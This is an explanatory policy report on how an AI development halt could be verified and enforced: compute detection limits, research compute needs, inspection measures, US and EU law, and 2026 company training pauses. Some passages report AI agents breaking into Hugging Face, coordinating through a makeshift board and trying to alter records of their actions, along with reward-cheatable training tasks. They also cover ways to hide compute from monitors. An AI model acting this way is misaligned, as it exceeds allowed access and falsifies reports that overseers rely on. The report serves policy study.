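Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not that it is impossible below that size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have secret methods. The newest heat-sensing satellites might also help. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across. The Federation expects it to pick up useful signs of data centres, though nobody has yet shown how small a site it could find.

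Their limits also assume that the owner is not trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. They acknowledge that they have not investigated concealment enough and that its potential is very uncertain. As a rough ceiling, they subtract the chips that researchers can trace to an owner from all those sold by the end of 2025, and guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for. This ceiling is too loose to be reassuring, since the largest data centre in the world contains about a million H100-equivalents. It is also unlikely that one party holds all the missing chips or keeps them in one place.

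Nor does the paper consider ordinary graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles to inspection, or what governments would do after they found a violation.

### What a site at the limit could compute

Ten thousand H100s, each performing a nominal 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A site just large enough for satellites to find reliably could therefore complete, in under four months, a training run larger than any publicly known in early 2024.

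The nominal speed is a cautious estimate. Epoch AI counts an H100 as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, its peak speed in the low-precision arithmetic that, as far as Epoch knows, most frontier training runs use. At that speed the run would take 58 days. But chips in a cluster never sustain their peak, and if they averaged half of it, the run would take close to 116 days.

This is a small site by current standards. Epoch AI's catalogue lists Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, which could finish the same run in about 25 hours at the nominal speed. A hidden site of 10,000 would have less than 1 per cent of that capacity. It could not keep up with the largest companies while they were free to build, but under a halt it would not need to, because the large sites would have stopped.

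The amount of training that an agreement permits determines how small a site inspectors have to find. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training above a set amount of computation. The limit is 10²⁷ FLOP in two of them, including Aguirre's, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁴ in the strictest, which would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. To exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, a violator would need more than 100,000 chips, which satellites would probably reveal. Exceeding 10²⁴ in the same time would take just over 100 chips, and satellites would be of almost no use in finding them.

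A violator with more time would need fewer chips. Over a year, about 32,000 H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP and about 3,200 could reach 10²⁶. A site with 3,200 H100s would draw only 3 or 4 MW, about as much as the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed.

Newer chips would also let a violator fit more computing into a site of the same size. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that the data centre had 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, and projected that it would have 904,000 running on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. The power needed for each H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At the later rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 MW, and a 10 MW site could hold about 23,000. Koopmanschap and Barten express their detection limit in chips, but detection depends on power and cooling, so the number of chips that can escape notice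 rises with each new generation. This trend would continue under a halt that allowed better chips for permitted work, but not under one that ended chip production.

Several data centres can also share one training run. Google has already trained Gemini models across more than one site. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each, and think a national government could probably hide any one of them. It is unclear how well this would work over long distances, because the sites must keep exchanging data. But Scher and Thiergart expect a government set on breaking an agreement to accept some loss of efficiency, and give a 30 per cent increase in cost as an example of what it could afford.

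For this reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten reach much the same preference by different reasoning, since inspectors never have to find a chip they have followed from the factory.

### Searching at home and searching abroad

A government looking for data centres in its territory can require utilities to hand over electricity records, which would show every customer with a large and constant load. It can compare these records with building permits, tax filings and customs declarations. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests adding company ownership records, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. A chiller on the roof of an office block proves little by itself, but it would be more suspicious if the tenant was a new company that had imported servers and asked for ten times the building's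 usual power supply.

Most importantly, officials with warrants can visit every suspected site, even if satellite images and electricity records leave 500 of them. The list of large data centres should be manageable. Pilz and Heim thought that about a third of the world's data centres were in the United States, and if that also held for those above 10 MW, the country had between about 110 and 440 of them in 2023. It has more now, but the police and tax authorities of a large country routinely handle far longer lists. Employees, landlords and suppliers can also report what they know, and the government can protect or reward them for it.

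Even when hardware is in plain view, someone has to check it. In 2024, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the Federation of American Scientists, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 of them by April 2025, and the company began to remove the extra ones only after public complaints. The turbines stood in the open at one of the best-known data centres in the world, and local authorities had the power to inspect the site, but outsiders discovered the extra turbines.

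Abroad, a government loses most of these tools. It can still use satellites without permission, but it needs access to the other country's airspace to fly aircraft there and the cooperation of its utilities to get electricity records. The clues can differ too. Epoch AI notes that substations in China are often inside ordinary rectangular buildings, whereas American ones are usually in the open, and many countries publish fewer permits.

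Satellite images are still useful for checking what foreign companies say about known sites. In April 2025 the developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished in an image taken earlier that month. The metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Outside researchers have also used images and public documents to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, another site they already knew about.

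Finding a secret foreign site is a different problem. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that Washington and its partners had no dependable way of following Chinese AI development. This is only indirect evidence about data centres, because AI development involves more than the location of chips. In 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help, which suggests it considers their present methods inadequate, though outsiders cannot tell how much those agencies already see.

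*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining satellite and infrared images with suppliers' records, news reports, social media posts and inspections of suspicious sites. According to the paper, these methods would probably still have difficulty finding a well-hidden data centre whose operators keep it secret. The other methods can show where to look, but only an inspection can confirm whether a suspicious building contains AI chips. Officials can enter a building in their own country with a warrant, but in another country they need the government's consent, and a government hiding a data centre would have a strong reason to refuse.

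## How much computing AI research needs

Searching for data centres is most useful for finding large training runs, but researchers develop more efficient algorithms in much smaller experiments. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. How well they could enforce those restrictions depends partly on whether experiments are as easy to detect as data centres.

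### From a small test to a frontier run

A new method usually begins as a small test. A researcher with an idea for a better way to arrange the parts of a neural network trains small models with and without the change, then compares how much compute each version needs to reach the same score. If the change helps, she tries it on larger models to learn whether the advantage lasts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who reported in 2025 that many ideas do well in small experiments and poorly at scale. Methods that still work on larger models go into a frontier run, which is too expensive for testing guesses.

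The table below gives rough sizes for these stages, assuming a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a nominal 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of sites.

| Stage | Compute | Chips and time | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 10²¹ FLOP | 8 H100s for a day and a half | Nothing distinctive |
| Test at a thousandth of the frontier run | 10²³ FLOP | 100 H100s for 12 days | Nothing distinctive |
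| Test at a hundredth of the frontier run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 H100s for 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| Frontier run | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 H100s for 116 days | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |

Only the frontier training run needs a site that satellites have a good chance of finding. But tests need more compute as the run they prepare for gets larger. A test using 1% of the compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP run would occupy 10,000 H100s for 12 days.

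### Methods that came from a few chips

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much computing the first stage has taken. He listed 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had published unusually full accounts of their work. All 36 concern pretraining, the first and main phase of training. For each method, he added up the operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

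About half of the methods would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a limit on total operations equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Eight H100s are more than a consumer owns, but they fit in one server, and Scher, a colleague of Barnett's, knows of no technique that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

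The Transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all language models now use, was one of the methods that took little compute to develop. The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 could repeat them in about eleven hours.

A quarter of the methods used almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculations, so their inventors could show that the results were unchanged without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading the training of one model over many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

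Requirements are rising. Barnett found that, excluding methods that used almost no operations, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If that continued to 2028, the median new method would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit on compute would then obstruct more research than it would now, but inspectors would still be unlikely to find a site of that size from outside. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He expects the same of export controls, since rival states already have enough chips for this kind of research.

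Barnett's totals understate the computing the research used, because he could count only published experiments. This leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies such as OpenAI kept to themselves. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, and might have managed with less. Barnett also counted methods without weighting them by importance, so half of the methods could easily account for much less than half of the progress.

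### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out where that gain came from.

The team first trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most improvements cut the compute by less than half. Together, all the improvements, including the move to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a higher factor, 21.7, because some improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for methods the team did not test brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

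They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design before it, at a range of sizes up to 29 million weights. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target to 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the same curves to about 10²² FLOP, the compute used for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352. Better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from gave a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that the team could reconstruct. Those gains total a factor of about 3,360, which leaves part of the original 22,000 unexplained.

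The second change shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which they had derived partly from models that were too small. Within the range they tested, it did about as well as the better rule that replaced it in 2022, and it fell behind only in larger runs. A secret team with a few dozen chips could make the same mistake and have no way to notice.

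The Transformer is a harder case for anyone enforcing a halt. It already far outperformed the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute, so its inventors could recognise its advantage in experiments small enough to hide. They needed large clusters only to get the rest of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of methods that do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones, which researchers without large clusters would discard. The team concludes that any limit on compute, including a legal one, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

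That conclusion rests on small experiments and a long extrapolation. The analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning behind newer reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the result, that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were building ever larger models. If so, people with only small machines would look for methods that work on them, and might find some. Barnett also expects scarce computing to push research toward such methods.

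### Whether compute limits research

AI companies spend heavily on experiments. The best public figure is for OpenAI, which spent one dollar on research compute in 2024 for every three on training, or a quarter of the combined total, according to the news outlet The Information. This figure covers only one company and is two years old.

Heavy spending on compute doesn't prove that research would stop without it. Researchers with fewer chips might design better experiments and choose among ideas more carefully. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is close to 0, they achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

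In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes. Their second model assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to a frontier run, and it gave an elasticity of about zero, which means they can hardly replace each other. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right. They also had no figures for research compute, so they applied OpenAI's ratio of one to three to every company and every year.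 This weakens the second estimate in particular, because it fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments by assumption.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson examines whether a fixed supply of chips would stop an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve their own successors. He uses a standard formula for the pace of progress, Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute and L is research labour, both measured relative to today. When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements. The L term then shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, so with compute fixed at today's level the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times the present one. A value of −0.4, taken from studies of American manufacturing, gives a ceiling of about 6. Davidson thinks this is implausibly low for AI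 research and puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which gives a ceiling of 32 or more.

One of his reasons is that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Another is that progress has not slowed even though the world can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs than it could ten years ago, because those runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI systems could multiply effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by at least 100,000 in under a year without new hardware.

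Unlike Davidson's thought experiment, a halt would cut compute while the researchers were still there, but his formula can be applied to that case too. If the number of researchers stayed the same and they lost 99 per cent of their compute, the pace of research would fall to about 4 per cent of its former level with ρ at −0.4, 6 per cent at −0.2, and 10 per cent at 0. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, it would fall to about 35 per cent. Nobody has tested the formula over such a large change, so these numbers are illustrations. They do suggest that a cut in compute would slow research a good deal on most positions in this dispute, and stop it altogether on few of them.

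Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They consider it an open question whether experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

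### How many people could carry on

A secret project also needs skilled people. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier. Counting only the technical staff of the leading companies gives the low figure. Counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company gives tens of millions, though most could not contribute much. If the true number is in the thousands, a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without colleagues and rival intelligence services noticing.

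Most researchers would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because of the risk of prison, the social stigma and the loss of investment. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. It also matters who continues, because a thousand scattered enthusiasts with home computers are less of a worry than a few hundred experts using a hidden data centre provided by a government.

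### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's paper lists 28 measures that could give one country confidence that people in another are not doing forbidden research. He considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret programme, a known company that generally obeys the law, and academics or hobbyists acting on their own.

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
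| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of requests to AI models |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Tighter security over algorithms, data and models that can do research |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find covert projects. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI version could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Research leaves fewer traces than a weapons programme, but any colleague involved might report it.

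Resident auditors would work full time inside the companies most able to break the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditing an AI company would be harder than inspecting a reactor, because forbidden research can look much like permitted research on a screen.

For that reason Scher also wants AI systems to read these organisations' code, experiment logs and documents. Such a system could report that a program contains a new training algorithm without showing the program to a foreign inspector. The inspectors would need proof that the review covered all the code, and they would have to trust the AI reviewer, which is difficult at present. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 agents work separately on security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke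 into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

Search warrants would let inspectors look through premises, files and computers. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search can find written records even after someone has moved the chips. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could approve the warrants, so that a government could not simply protect its own laboratories.

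One of the chip measures uses the finding by Gundlach and colleagues. A secret team might discover a promising method on a small cluster, but it would want a large one to confirm and exploit it. Inspectors could therefore check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that were unknown before the halt. This would keep the team off the world's largest machines, but it would not stop a team with a large hidden site of its own.

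Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, and that careless rules could obstruct research unrelated to frontier AI. He does not settle which research to forbid, although many of the checks depend on that decision, and it is hard to predict where a line of research will lead. He is uncertain how easy verification would be. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, he sees hidden data centres as the weak point.

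### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that people do most of the work, which is changing quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI reports using AI in almost every part of the company, though its GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

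The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR very tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic employees told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

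Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show competitors how to go faster.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks compute for experiments did contribute. Researchers with AI assistants produce more ideas worth testing, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling labour alone raises the pace by about 46 per cent, and doubling both inputs doubles it. On this account, AI's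 own share of the speed-up is less than half, and Tadepalli takes this as a reason to favour rules that restrict research compute.

For a halt, the more important change is that a list of human researchers would be much less useful. Scher notes that AI systems are trivial to copy and that a small one can run on consumer hardware. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but a secret project would need chips and a copy of a capable enough model, and would no longer need to recruit anyone whose absence might attract attention.

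AI research might not need many chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least several million such researchers. A hundredth of that compute would sustain tens of thousands, roughly the number of people Scher estimates can now advance the frontier. These artificial researchers would still need more chips for experiments. How much a hidden site could achieve would therefore depend on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of those chips, which Whitfill, Wu and Davidson could not settle.

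A halt that left existing models in use would also have to stop them from doing research. Inspectors could scan requests and replies for forbidden work, or allow chips to run only approved models. But users could disguise their requests, and neither measure would cover chips outside the monitoring system. Deleting models would not solve the problem either. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett thinks it could be impossible to prove to another country that every copy is gone. He would prefer that governments prevent such models from being trained.

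They may have little time left to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI systems will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

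## How one government could halt AI development at home

A government that wanted to stop AI development would begin with the companies it already knows, because a few large firms do most frontier work. Secret data centres and scattered researchers would remain a problem. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so American law could reach more of it than any other country's law could.

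### The steps of a halt

The law would first have to set a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which nobody could train a model without permission. The threshold determines how many people the law affects, from a few large companies at 10²⁷ FLOP to anyone with a hundred or so chips at 10²⁴. The law would also have to add up the compute used in every stage of a model's development. Otherwise a company could pretrain a model just below the limit, treat the later reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as a separate run, and end up far above it.

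Owners of large clusters would then have to register where their chips are, how many they have and who rents them. The size threshold must be set carefully, because owners of smaller clusters can train for longer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster just below that size could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under twelve days at full speed. To include every site that could do so within a year, a register would have to cover clusters of about 3,200 H100s or more, roughly a thirtieth of the size Biden chose.

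Inspectors can watch a few sites more closely than hundreds. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore suggests gathering AI compute in a small number of secure, declared data centres. This would change little for the big cloud companies, which already run very large sites. Universities and smaller firms would have to ship their servers elsewhere, rent computing time or switch the machines off, and they would probably expect compensation. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers alone, but think this may not be possible if dangerous work comes to need very little compute.

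Officials could then decide what to allow on the registered chips. Under a complete halt, they would refuse every application to train a more capable general model. Owners could still run existing models, and might get a licence to train a small one for a narrow purpose such as reading medical scans. An applicant would state how many chips the run needed and for how long, and officials could work out the largest model that could be trained on those chips in that time.

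A government could also make forbidden training physically difficult. Barnett and colleagues list limits on the connections between chips as one control for a whole data centre. Pretraining a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can run on a few dozen. If engineers removed the fast links between small groups of chips, the site could still serve customers but would pretrain large models very slowly. This works less well against reinforcement learning, because much of it consists of running a model many times and scoring the answers, which separate groups of chips can do.

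Inspectors would count the chips, check them against the register and compare the owner's declarations with what the machines were doing. If a company claimed that 50,000 chips were answering customers' requests, its customer bills should roughly match that much use.

Penalties would have to be large enough to deter companies. California's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, about the price of 33 H100 chips. A company that expected billions of dollars from a better model could treat such a fine as a business expense. Prison terms for executives or confiscation of the company's chips would be much harder to ignore.

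As a last resort, officials could cut a data centre's power, but disconnecting it from the grid would not be enough. Data centres have backup generators, often with fuel for a day or more, and a few have their own gas turbines. Police would have to enter and shut down the machines, or block fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out. Many data centres also host ordinary websites and business records, so it would usually be better to switch off only particular rows of servers.

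### Which powers exist already

The technology for most of these steps is ready. Barnett and colleagues graded 35 measures that could help to stop dangerous AI work. They saw no technological hurdles for 15 of them, expected 12 to need significant effort, and judged that 8 lacked even a working prototype. The legal position is weaker, as this comparison for the United States suggests:

| Step | Technical readiness, according to Barnett and colleagues | Legal position |
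|---|---|---|
| Set a compute threshold | High | A president has set one for reporting; a ban on training probably needs a new law |
| Decide which data centres to monitor | Medium | A president has required reports on the largest clusters |
| Move chips into declared sites | Medium | Probably needs a new law |
| Restrict what a whole data centre does | High | Probably needs a new law |
| Inspect data centres | High | Compulsory audits may need a new law |

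Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large training runs and safety test results. The order did not stop them from training. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 requiring regular reports but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A later president could issue a similar one, but an order to report training runs is much easier to defend in court than an order to stop them.

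The US government tried a different power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI companies to consider how they would establish their users' nationality.

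Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic examined a demonstration and concluded that it exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to the letter described in Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*.

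The order showed that the government could make a leading company withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people on the same day it asked. However, the order restricted the use of finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Most proposals for a halt describe nearly the reverse.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that it is debatable whether this rule covers a chatbot whose weights never leave the country. He mentions two other laws that might apply, one on arms exports and one on economic emergencies. All three deal with foreign threats or transactions, so they look like a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model in Virginia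 for its own use.

Officials can also ask companies to hold back. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave it only to a small group of approved partners. Such requests are quick, but no court can enforce them, and they depend on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the administration.

### Four ways to slow the leading companies

AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published the most detailed plan for domestic action, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. AI Futures Project thinks the government could require American companies to slow down immediately, with little preparation, though an agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. It proposes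 four options, all of which it calls tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies could use their compute only for inference for outside customers and would have to leave any spare chips idle. They would keep earning money from existing models but would have no chips for frontier training or experiments. This rule is relatively easy to check because every training run would break it, so an auditor would not have to judge whether a run was dangerous.

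Companies could still make some progress during a pause. They might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The pause would also stop safety research that needs large amounts of compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt that work, but says inspectors would struggle to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can manage a more flexible rule.

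One such rule might require each company to devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. This would discourage them from passing off other work as safety research, because they would pay for the computing and their competitors would get the results.

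The group acknowledges that companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and would then learn less from the research about their newest models. It suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raising it as regulators learn. The inference share also needs protection, because a customer could generate training data with a company's model and sell it back to the company, so the company would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on its customers' data.

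A third proposal would let a company use an AI system for AI development only if the system had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get each new model before the company could use it to build the next one, and a model with hidden aims would have less opportunity to influence its successor. The group projects that this rule would allow faster progress than the compute shares at first and slower progress later, when the group believes extra time is more valuable. Auditors would have to examine the models' work and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks is achievable with practice.

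The last option is a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an existential catastrophe in the coming months, and the government would keep that chance at or below a set figure. The group's example is 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months that gives a combined chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent, if the risks are independent. This is close to the 40 per cent risk that the group thinks might remain under a well-run system, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The group contrasts these numbers with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

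The risk limit would reward companies for using safer methods, but it depends heavily on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute would be harder to abuse because it would treat every company alike.

The team agrees that aggressive slowing should start at about the time when companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong measures would already be worthwhile, but all support trying a moderate version now.

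### What happened when companies stopped their own training

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's models broke into those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company had also found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

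OpenAI stopped only part of its work. By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards. Immediately after the attack, it had blocked research programs that could run code or reach the internet, and it then let them resume one by one. Many Astra programs were still waiting for more secure systems, and safety work had priority.

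The new safeguards included automated monitoring of the models' actions. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitored. A government that wanted similar monitoring at every large data centre would have to pay for the extra compute or make the owners pay for it.

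Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of that training had resumed by 31 August. In the spring, the company had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month, when automated checks and staff were failing to keep up with the number of new tasks. During that freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, including some on which a model could cheat.

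These pauses suggest that companies can stop a particular kind of training at short notice and restart it later without losing the project. They are weaker evidence about a full halt, because each company chose what to stop and for how long, and neither reported stopping pretraining that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic also called for a lawful, verifiable way for companies to slow down together.

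### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission can keep a model out of Europe more easily than it can stop a company from building one.

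The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in Biden's order. According to Tam's *United States*, New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans. Such plans may make companies more careful, but none of these laws limits how much compute a company can use or how capable its models can become.

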